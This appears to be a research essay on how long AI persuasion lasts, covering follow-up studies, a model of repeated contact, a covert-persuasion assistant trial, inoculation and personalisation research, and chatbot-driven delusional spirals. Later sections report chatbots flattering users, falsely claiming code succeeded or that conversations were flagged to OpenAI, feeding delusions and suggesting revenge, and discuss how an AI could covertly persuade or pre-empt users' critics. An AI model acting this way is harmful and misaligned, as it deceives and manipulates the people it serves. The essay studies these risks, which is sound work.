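The effect of television advertising fades faster than this. In 2006, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry to randomize the start dates and volume of his television advertisements in each media market. A telephone poll of about 1,000 voters a day tracked the results. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), they reported that the advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but that the effect had almost disappeared about a week later.

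Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, found a similar pattern in the 2000 presidential election and lower-level races in 2006. Most of the advertisements' effect disappeared quickly, though in the presidential race some of it lasted at least six weeks. They suggested that two mental processes produced this pattern. Sometimes people answer a question about a candidate with whatever comes to mind, so an advertisement affects their answer only while they remember it. At other times they adjust their overall opinion of the candidate while watching, and keep the new opinion after forgetting the reason for it. The same two processes could explain why AI persuasion seems to have a large temporary part and a small lasting one.

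The effects of some human conversations have lasted much longer than those of advertisements. In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and shares stories in return. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied 56 canvassers who talked to voters about transgender people, and found that the conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants and transgender people, they found small effects that lasted at least four months. Conversations about immigration that contained only arguments had no effect.

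AI has so far succeeded with the opposite approach, which is to supply facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight ways of instructing a model to persuade, including deep canvassing and storytelling, and this one worked best. But they compared the methods immediately after the conversation, and the one that works best then may not be the one that lasts. Sheen found that only stories still had an effect after seven weeks, which is consistent with the doorstep experiments, though that result comes from a much weaker model.

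These comparisons across studies are loose. The Texas advertisements had to reach people at home, where many would have been half-watching or out of the room, while the AI experiments paid people for their attention. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a human and an AI in the same experiment. Some of their participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained, from his experience with students, why he supported the immigration policy. The video's effect fell from 0.35 to 0.20 points over five weeks, almost the same decline as the chatbot's.

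These results give no sign that AI persuasion lasts unusually long for the size of its initial effect. The strongest recent models have a larger effect to begin with, so some of it was still measurable after ten months.

### Why the follow-ups may mislead

Lin and colleagues lost 16% of their participants before the follow-up. When they assumed that the effect on all of these people had disappeared completely, retention fell from 34% to 25%. The same assumption would reduce the 57% in the study by Chen and colleagues, where a third of the participants did not return, to about 37%. The ten-month figure would fall from 14% to about 10%. These figures are pessimistic, because people who ignore a survey invitation have not necessarily changed their minds back.

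A small remaining effect is also hard to detect. Lin and colleagues simulated experiments with 400 combinations of sample size, effect and rate of fading. An ordinary comparison between groups detected the immediate effect in 83% of them, but the later effect in only 41%. They therefore compared each person's immediate and later changes instead. When they used an ordinary comparison of the two groups' candidate preferences at the follow-up in their real data, they estimated retention at 26%, but could not rule out zero.

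Lin and colleagues' own method of estimating retention has a weakness, because people may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI, and those changes can last too. This method put retention at 50% for the intention to vote for Harris and 63% for Trump. When Lin and colleagues compared the groups directly, the effect on voting for Harris was about 3 points both immediately and at the follow-up, while the effect on voting for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost nothing. The two methods give such different results that no single retention figure from the study deserves much confidence.

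The way researchers run these experiments can also change how long the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues showed participants their ratings from before and after the conversation and asked them to explain the difference. Writing out a reason for a new opinion may help it last. The researchers then revealed that the AI had set out to persuade, and encouraged anyone whose views had changed to reflect on how and why. Lin and colleagues also told participants afterwards not to treat the AI's messages as impartial advice. A real propagandist would not give this warning, so some of the measured fading may be a response to it.

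Survey answers have no consequences for participants, who may say what they think the researchers want to hear. This is less likely to explain an effect that is still there after ten months, because few people would remember exactly what they had said by then.

Participants go on reading the news and talking to other people between the two surveys. Because the control group lives through the same events, comparing the groups still measures the conversation's effect, but it doesn't explain why that effect shrank. Some people may have forgotten the AI's arguments, while others may have heard better ones from the other side. An AI in constant contact with someone could restore a forgotten argument by repeating it, but it would have to answer a good objection. The reason for any lasting effect is also uncertain, since the conversation may have led someone to read more about the subject, and that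 reading may have sustained the new view.

### From attitudes to loyalty

These studies measured strangers' views on a single policy, candidate or moral question. They did not measure loyalty, and the AI did not try to win support for itself.

Donations are the closest measure of readiness to act for a cause, and they showed no detectable effect after a few months. But the conversations with the AI were meant only to get people to donate that day, not to make them regular supporters, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. Still, the result shows that a large effect on behaviour need not create a habit.

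Lin and colleagues also measured whether an AI could make existing supporters more likely to vote. Talking to an AI that favoured their own candidate raised the stated likelihood by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 points among Harris supporters. More than a month later, 44% of the increase remained among Trump supporters and 39% among Harris supporters. Assuming the effect had disappeared in everyone who dropped out, the figure was 27% in both groups. Most of these supporters had already said they were certain to vote, which left little room for an increase. Stated likelihood of voting is closer to loyalty than a change of opinion is, but it still only reflects what people say they intend to do.

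There is also some evidence that making people surer of their views is harder than making them doubt. In the experiments reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen or weaken participants' existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they raised it. An AI trying to build loyalty would need to raise people's confidence, and those it persuaded might lose confidence just as easily when another AI talks to them.

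Averages also don't show how unevenly people were persuaded, which matters for loyalty. The 1.9 pp that remained after ten months could mean that almost everyone had moved by about 2 points, which would hardly affect anyone's behaviour. It could equally mean that one person in twenty had kept a shift of 38 points while everyone else had gone back to their old view. A political movement could start with that one person in twenty.

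## Does repeated contact add up?

Most of the change produced by one conversation with an AI disappears within weeks, but someone in constant contact would talk to the AI again before the change faded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves to future research whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effect. Simple arithmetic shows what repeated contact would do if every conversation worked like those already measured.

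### A model of renewal

Suppose an AI could move someone at most C points on a 100-point scale. Each conversation closes a fixed share g of the gap between the person's current shift and C, so the gains shrink as the shift grows. Only a share r of the shift remains by the next conversation.

If the shift is x just after one conversation, it is rx just before the next. That conversation closes a share g of the remaining gap, C − rx, which brings the shift to rx + g(C − rx). Eventually each conversation gains only as much as the person has lost since the last one. From then on, the shift just after a conversation stays at

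gC / (1 − r(1 − g))

The effect of a first conversation, 12.9 pp, comes from the experiments with the ten-month follow-up. The first conversation starts from zero, so it moves the person by gC. If the ceiling C is 50 pp, a figure nobody has measured, g is about 0.26. If 40% of a shift survives a month, which is within the range Hackenburg and colleagues found, and the rate of loss is steady, 81% would survive a week and 97% a day.

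The table gives the resulting shifts in percentage points. It illustrates the model and does not report any measurements of repeated contact.

| Contact | Just after each conversation | Just before the next | One month after contact stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation only | 13 | – | 5 |
| Monthly | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Weekly | 32 | 26 | 13 |
| Daily | 46 | 45 | 18 |

In this model, more frequent contact produces a larger shift but doesn't slow the fading afterwards. Everyone loses 60% of their shift in the first month without the AI. A daily user's shift would take about six weeks to fall from 46 pp to 13 pp, and from then on it would fade just as it would for someone who had just had their first conversation.

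The length of the relationship also matters little in this model. A week of daily conversations would produce a shift of 41 percentage points, and another year would add only 5 more. If real companions become much more influential over the years, the reasons must be ones the model leaves out.

The result for daily contact depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. If the ceiling were 20 pp instead of 50, daily contact would produce a shift of just under 20 pp, while the monthly figure would fall only from 18 to 15 pp. The model is therefore a poor guide to how far constant contact could move someone, but it shows that even a large shift can depend entirely on continued contact.

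### The part that does not fade

The model fails over longer periods because it leaves out the small part of the effect that was still measurable after ten months. The important question is whether further conversations make this lasting part larger.

In one of two versions of the model, about a seventh of the shift from each conversation is permanent, and the rest fades fast enough to match the one-month results. After a year of weekly conversations, the permanent part would add up to about 35 percentage points. If the conversations then stopped, most of the total shift would remain.

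In the other version, only the first conversation leaves anything permanent, and later ones just renew the temporary part. Three months after the same year of weekly contact, less than 3 percentage points would be left. Both versions fit the results for a single conversation equally well, so we can't determine which is right from single-conversation experiments, however many we run.

If the lasting part of the effect consists of facts and reasons that people remember, each conversation could supply new ones, and the lasting part would grow. But it might instead come from a minority of people who were already open to the idea and needed only one conversation to adopt it. More conversations with everyone else might then achieve very little.

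### An assistant that argued for eight weeks

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) is the closest test so far of repeated persuasion. The researchers built an AI assistant that resembled products such as ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. Participants had four weeks to get used to the assistant before any persuasion about the main topic began. In that time, their trust in it rose slightly on average, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

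The researchers then divided 3,160 people at random. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with secret instructions about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to every citizen. When a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, the assistant was to add a sentence or two arguing against the person's view of UBI. Everyone else used the ordinary assistant, and at the end 632 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued with them about UBI.

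Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote among participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

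The covert effect did not build up over time either. Velez and colleagues asked about UBI in seven weekly surveys and detected no effect in any of them and no clear upward trend.

This is weak evidence that repeated contact does not add up, because the participants received very little persuasion. They had about 65 conversations each on average, and the assistant brought up UBI in only about two. It never came up for four in ten people, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app to prompt it. When the assistant did mention UBI, the relevant sentences came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Two mentions in eight weeks is roughly monthly contact. In the model, monthly contact produces a shift only 1.4 times as large as a single conversation, so this experiment would have had trouble detecting accumulation even if it occurred.

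An AI assistant that waits for its users to raise politics will have few openings to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when only 5.75% of American conversations with its assistant Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting. An assistant could raise the subject itself, but users would then be more likely to notice that it was trying to persuade them.

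Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Among people who heard the assistant's argument because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Passing remarks in conversations about something else may persuade people only weakly, however often they recur.

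There is also slight evidence that the effect of these remarks faded quickly. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation that offered an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one in the week before it, and 0.034 for the whole sample. Fading would produce this pattern, but so might some other difference between people who had recently discussed the economy and people who had not.

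The same assistant was more effective when the conversation was about the subject. During the preliminary month, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. For some of them, the assistant presented social media favourably instead of giving a balanced account, which moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, 0.101 (60%) remained. Effects fade by a similar amount after conversations with unfamiliar chatbots, so a few weeks of regular use does not seem to have made this one unusually durable.

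No participant had repeated open, persuasive conversations about UBI, though such conversations would be closer to what Barnes imagined when she compared a companion to an opinionated spouse. The experiment also doesn't show what happens after repeated persuasion stops. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey participants again four weeks after the final survey, but cancelled this because the effect they wanted to follow was so small.

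Their results do suggest that persuasion can make people less likely to stay in contact with an AI. People with the covertly persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased or say that it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to go on using it, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They used it about as much as everyone else during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week. An AI that depends on people choosing to return might lose some of those it most needs to persuade.

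### Four weekly debates

The *Talk2AI* conversations were longer and stayed on one subject. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four conversations, one week apart, with GPT-4o or a model from Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral. The subject was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Each side sent ten messages per conversation. Afterwards participants rated from 1 to 100 how strong their original arguments still seemed, and also rated how much the conversation had changed their views.

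Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed these ratings in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* and found that people mostly stayed close to their first convictions. Those who were highly convinced after the first conversation seldom became much less so, and ratings that changed tended to move only to a neighbouring level. Participants' reports of having changed their opinion shifted more than their convictions did. Carrillo and colleagues therefore treat these reports as a sense of having been influenced, which does not necessarily mean that a belief has changed.

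If these conversations had worked like the British ones, the model would predict a shift of 13 points after the first and 28 after the fourth. People's convictions did not shift that much, but the study's design gives several reasons not to expect them to. First, the researchers told the AI to point out fallacies in the person's opening argument, not to win the person over to a particular position. They also told it to keep replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject.

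Participants also had help in resisting the AI. The chat page offered ready-made prompts for demanding more detail, explaining why the AI was wrong or asking whether it was sure. The prompts made the debates livelier, but a company or an AI trying to win supporters would be unlikely to encourage people to argue back.

The ratings have two further weaknesses. Every participant talked to an AI, so there is no untreated group to show how convictions would have changed without these conversations. Participants also first rated their convictions after the first conversation, so the starting point already includes any change that conversation caused. The study can therefore show only whether the later conversations added something. It also covers unusually persistent people, since only 814 of the 2,644 who registered completed all four conversations.

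*Talk2AI* is more informative about differences between people. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much someone said their opinion had changed. Measured traits and conversation features together explained about 17% of the variation in these reports, rising to 55% when the analysis also included each person's general tendency to report change. People therefore differed consistently in whether they said the AI had influenced them. Constant contact might have a large effect on a susceptible minority even if the average barely moved. However, the study did not test whether that minority's beliefs had actually changed.

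### Hearing the same claim again

Repetition can make a claim more believable even when nobody argues for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In an early experiment, Hasher and colleagues had people judge the truth of obscure statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. People rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not the repeated statements were true. According to *That’s just like, your opinion, man*, later studies found the same effect even when people knew a statement was wrong.

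*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the effect in people aged 5 to 80, and for rumours, marketing claims and opinions as well as trivia. The effect seems to appear whatever the source of the statement. An AI could exploit this without being good at arguing, by repeating the same claim in its answers to unrelated questions.

Repetition can add only so much. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them, but the second exposure added the most and each later one added less. This resembles the model's assumption that there is less left to gain with each conversation.

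*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested how long repetition makes statements seem truer. Its 567 participants judged statements immediately, a day, a week and a month after first seeing them. Repeated statements seemed truer at every interval, with an average rating of 4.52 against 4.14 for new ones, but the difference shrank as the interval grew. Even the effect of familiarity seems to need further repetition to last.

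These experiments mostly test statements that people have little reason to care about. Finding a piece of trivia slightly more plausible is far from changing one's politics, and even further from loyalty. Repetition is more likely to help an AI persuade people of claims that support a belief, such as that a certain scandal happened, than of the belief itself.

### Trust grows with use

The model assumes that, apart from the shrinking gap, each conversation is as effective as the one before. An AI might become less effective as it runs out of new facts, since much of its persuasive power seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes. It might also become more effective as people come to trust it.

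*Tailored to you*, a trial by Google DeepMind, shows how quickly people's feelings towards an AI can change. On each of five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to a chatbot about relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a friendship. One group's chatbot kept no information between conversations, another group's received summaries of their earlier ones, and a third group's used a profile based on a long questionnaire.

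People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed. Their closeness ratings averaged 4.2 and rose by about 0.15 points per session, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose at nearly the same rate. They also became more willing to follow its advice. Neither a memory nor a profile made people feel closer to the chatbot or find it more competent.

On the first day, personalisation made people less ready to take advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. But the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so the instructions for personalising its answers may have been responsible. By the fifth day, the personalised chatbots had made up much of the difference.

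At the end of the five days, participants felt more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Those who used the chatbot with a memory or the one without any personal information had also become less comfortable asking people for advice. Barnes's argument requires an AI that people trust more than their other sources, and participants shifted slightly in that direction.

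Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so some of the increases may come from answering the same questions every day rather than from the conversations. More importantly, the trial cannot show that growing trust makes people easier to persuade, because the chatbot was not trying to change anyone's beliefs. Velez and colleagues did find a larger effect among participants who had trusted their assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 among the others), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

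### Knowing the person

An AI in constant contact with someone would also learn a great deal about them. In single conversations, this knowledge has made little difference to how persuasive AI is, though many people fear it would make AI far more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models information such as a person's age, politics, initial opinion and reasons for holding it. They tried putting the information in the model's instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and using the information to select the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the effect, and no method added more than 1 percentage point.

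In an American study described in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026), the political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues tested arguments about immigration and schools on nearly 3,700 people. An AI wrote some participants a message based on their demographic details and gave others a general argument for the opposing view. The arguments shifted people's views by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored messages did no better than the general ones.

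Other experiments make personalisation look more effective, but they are easy to misread. Carrillo and colleagues cite a debate experiment with 820 people in which GPT-4, given basic personal details, had 81.7% higher odds of changing someone's mind than a human opponent had. That figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it does not isolate the benefit of the details.

Lin and colleagues' experiments can mislead in a similar way. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that in three of them, every participant received answers tailored to their political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But a fourth experiment included a group that received untailored answers, and it found no significant difference between the tailored and untailored groups.

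Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on a subject nobody could already have an opinion about. Their 407 participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier, and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. A chatbot then argued against the experts. For some participants it explained its points in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it wrote warmly, with compliments and emojis.

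The neutral chatbot that did not tailor its explanations was the most persuasive. Adding tailoring or warmth alone made it less persuasive, but a chatbot with both did about as well as one with neither. Most people who had first approved the budget changed their decision, whichever version they talked to. The chatbot announced its tailoring in phrases like "Let me explain it based on your background", which is clumsier than the way a friend would talk, so the result may partly reflect poor execution.

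*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations and found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than general ones. Correctly tailored messages beat general ones in only one of its two studies. A chatbot working from a few facts about a stranger will probably misjudge people quite often, while one that has talked to someone every day for a year should do so less.

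All these studies gave the AI only the kind of personal details people enter on a form. Long contact could also reveal which arguments a person had rejected, what they worried about and whose opinion they respected. Petrova reports that Argyle and her colleagues thought personalisation might work much better over months or years. Nobody has tested that in political persuasion, and the weak results from single conversations are poor evidence against it.

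Continued contact would add to this knowledge. In the DeepMind trial, participants revealed more about themselves with each session, and the number of personal details rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In an exercise at the end of the trial, people who had used the chatbot with memory accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot had none, but not more of its impossible ones. *Tailored to you* summarises an earlier trial of relationship-seeking AI, in which memory of past chats made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool but did not make it more appealing.

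## What happens when an AI answers each doubt as it comes up?

An AI that talks to someone every day will often hear about their doubts. The person may mention that a colleague laughed at an idea, or ask whether a news story could be true. The AI can answer each doubt immediately, without the roomful of people that the Chinese study groups needed.

An AI can also prepare someone for an objection before they hear it. Psychologists have studied this kind of preparation since the 1960s. The evidence on how well an AI answers doubts is newer and less direct. It comes from studies of chatbots that argue people out of false beliefs, and from the chat logs of people whose chatbots encouraged such beliefs.

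### Refuting an objection in advance

The psychologist William McGuire compared resistance to persuasion with immunity to disease. According to his inoculation theory, people who see a weak attack on their belief, along with a refutation, will resist a stronger attack later. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) describe two reasons for this in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Warning people that someone may try to mislead them motivates them to defend their belief, and the refutation gives them the arguments to do it with.

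Researchers ran five experiments with 11,759 people to measure how long an inoculating message protects against misinformation. In one, participants estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Other participants read an inoculating message before the petition, and their average estimate rose from 85% to 92%, so the message must have persuaded them as well as protected them.

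The other experiments used a short video about emotionally manipulative language and a game in which players learned the tricks behind fake news by spreading some themselves. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the protective effect in standard deviations.

| Format | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
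| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about fake news | 0.78 | 0.24 (not distinguishable from zero) | not detectable | not detectable |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half of its effect in eight days. A second reading seems to have restored some of the protection, but the difference between one reading and two was not statistically significant. The group that read it twice had also read it more recently, 21 days before the final test instead of 29, which may explain part of the difference.

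The video kept 78% of its effect without any booster. The most effective booster was a second video that reviewed how to recognise manipulative language. After people watched it, the protection was at least as strong as at the start. A booster that only repeated the warning about misinformation did little. In all three formats, the best predictor of protection was how much people remembered.

These experiments protected people against misinformation, but the method doesn't require the protected belief to be true. An AI could tell its user that critics will call it manipulative, give a weak version of their argument and then refute it. Constant contact would help. The AI might know that the user's sceptical sister is visiting on Sunday and what she is likely to say. It could also give a small booster in every conversation. Maertens and colleagues suggest that enough boosters might make the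 forgetting level off, though they tested only one. Their results also suggest that an AI would gain more by reminding its user why an objection is wrong than by stirring up fear of the people who make it.

The attack in the climate experiment was mild, however. The petition moved unprotected readers by less than five points. A close friend with a good argument would be a much harder test.

### What makes an AI's rebuttals work

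In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one element of the conversation at a time to find out what makes an AI's answers to doubts persuasive. Their 2,193 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI that argued against the theory.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
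|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
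| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that made a large difference. Without them, the AI told stories, drew analogies and appealed to people's feelings. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Length mattered much less. The short replies had about half as many words as the standard ones, but the AI kept two-thirds of its claims and mostly cut the friendly remarks. A single message without dialogue kept an estimated 79% of the effect. The true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 101%, so dialogue may still add something.

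Costello and colleagues tailored every version of the AI's messages, and even the single message responded to the reasons the person had given. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how well the same facts would work if the AI sent them to everyone. Adapting a message to someone's age or job is a different kind of tailoring, and it has added little in other studies. An AI has to know about a doubt to answer it, and a user in constant contact with the AI will often tell it their doubts.

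The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so it may have missed small effects from some of the other ingredients. The version without facts also lacked sources and logical argument, and removing any of the three could have made the difference.

It is uncertain whether an AI could defend a false belief equally well. An AI arguing against a conspiracy theory usually has most of the evidence on its side, while one defending a falsehood would have to invent evidence or select it carefully. Inventing it might work for a while, because people are bad at noticing an AI's false claims and a large number of claims seems to be persuasive in itself. But a user who checked an invented claim might stop trusting the AI altogether. The experiments in which an AI failed to make people surer of their political views are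 another reason to doubt that it would work, although an AI that answers doubts only has to restore confidence to its earlier level.

People can also dismiss an AI's answers without checking any facts. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an earlier study of the same kind of debunking chatbot. The participants most invested in a conspiracy theory tended to resist, and some called the chatbot gullible or naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows." Someone who had begun to doubt an AI's cause could similarly dismiss the AI's answers by deciding that it just repeats whatever its makers want.

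In *Just the Facts*, people were harder to persuade if they had judged earlier arguments against a conspiracy theory to be weak, but not if they had simply heard many of them. This fits inoculation theory, and it suggests that an AI that presented weak versions of every objection might make its user more resistant to the real ones. The evidence is thin, because this was one of many comparisons the researchers made after seeing the data.

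### Fifty requests for a reality check

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. The fullest account is DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation for which Brooks shared his entire chat history. He spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

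The conversation began when Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain it. He had used chatbots for a couple of years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and had come to trust ChatGPT. When he shared sceptical thoughts about how physics models the world, ChatGPT called them "incredibly insightful", and its tone grew more flattering. Brooks had not finished high school and was suspicious of the praise. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

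Over the three weeks, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. It also adapted to his worries. When he wanted proof, it wrote programs meant to break the encryption that protects online payments. They made little progress, but ChatGPT falsely reported that they had succeeded, and Brooks did not have the expertise to notice. It then urged him to warn the authorities and drafted his messages to security experts and government agencies. The only reply came from a mathematician who asked for proof. ChatGPT said the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and later said that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

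Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcript. Nolan (2025) reported in the Chinese edition of Fortune that Adler found ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Someone who wanted a human to look into the chatbot's behaviour could easily believe that help was already on the way.

Michigan Public (2026), an American radio network, reported that Brooks began to doubt the discovery when none of the experts responded. He asked ChatGPT again whether it had made everything up, and it replied, "The work is sound." He then described the discovery to Gemini, a Google chatbot that he used at work. Gemini said the chances of it being real were "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this, and after a long exchange it admitted that the story was false.

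The journalists gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from various points in the conversation and asked them to continue it. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had been more sceptical earlier because Brooks gave it the whole fantastic story in his first message, whereas ChatGPT had helped to build the story piece by piece.

Experts disagree about how ill Brooks was. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic, and Brooks said he had smoked for decades without such problems. His case shows that a chatbot can keep answering doubts for three weeks, but not how many people it would convince.

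### How a chatbot keeps a delusion going

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers used another AI to label the 391,562 messages in the logs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they agreed with or flattered the user, and 37.5% described the user or their ideas as hugely significant. The chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against what a user believed. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but its successor, GPT-5, also produced sycophantic and delusional messages.

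Some of these users behaved in ways that looked much more like loyalty than like a change of opinion in a survey. They feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and invented rituals and coded messages to carry its personality into new conversations. One man, who believed that a company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards.

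Logs alone cannot show whether the chatbot drove the delusion or merely went along with it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate these possibilities by analysing the same people's messages in order. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so. This influence fades with each turn, and after n turns it is

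β × e^(−λn)

where β is its initial strength and λ is how quickly it fades. Mehta and colleagues estimated the influence that users and chatbots had on each other and on their own later messages. The strengths and averages in the table are in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until half of it is gone | Average across the logs |
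|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written. This could explain why Gemini and Claude encouraged Brooks when the journalists had them take over partway through his conversation, but Gemini did not when he started a new conversation with it.

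A new conversation should therefore help break the spiral, but only if the chatbot starts without context from earlier ones. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of previous conversations in February 2025, three months before Brooks asked about pi. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed his transcript, pointed out that with this memory, a fresh chat is "actually not fresh". The memory that gives a chatbot detailed information about a user could also carry its earlier mistakes into every new conversation.

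A half-life of two and a half turns may be only a few minutes, so the model describes how a delusion survives within a conversation, not how long someone goes on believing it. The model is also based on a statistical pattern in the logs of just 19 people, all of whom had come to harm. An experiment that tried to make people delusional could settle the matter, but Mehta and colleagues considered it unethical.

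### Why careful reasoning may not be enough

One might expect a sensible user to see through a chatbot that always agrees with them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea with a simulated user who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. Suppose that vaccines are safe, but she starts out thinking it equally likely that they are dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

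1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
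4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

With these numbers, each report multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5. She needs only 12 more reports of danger than of safety to become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim when the chatbot was always impartial, but did so in half of the conversations when it was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic only 10% of the time misled the user significantly more often than an impartial one.

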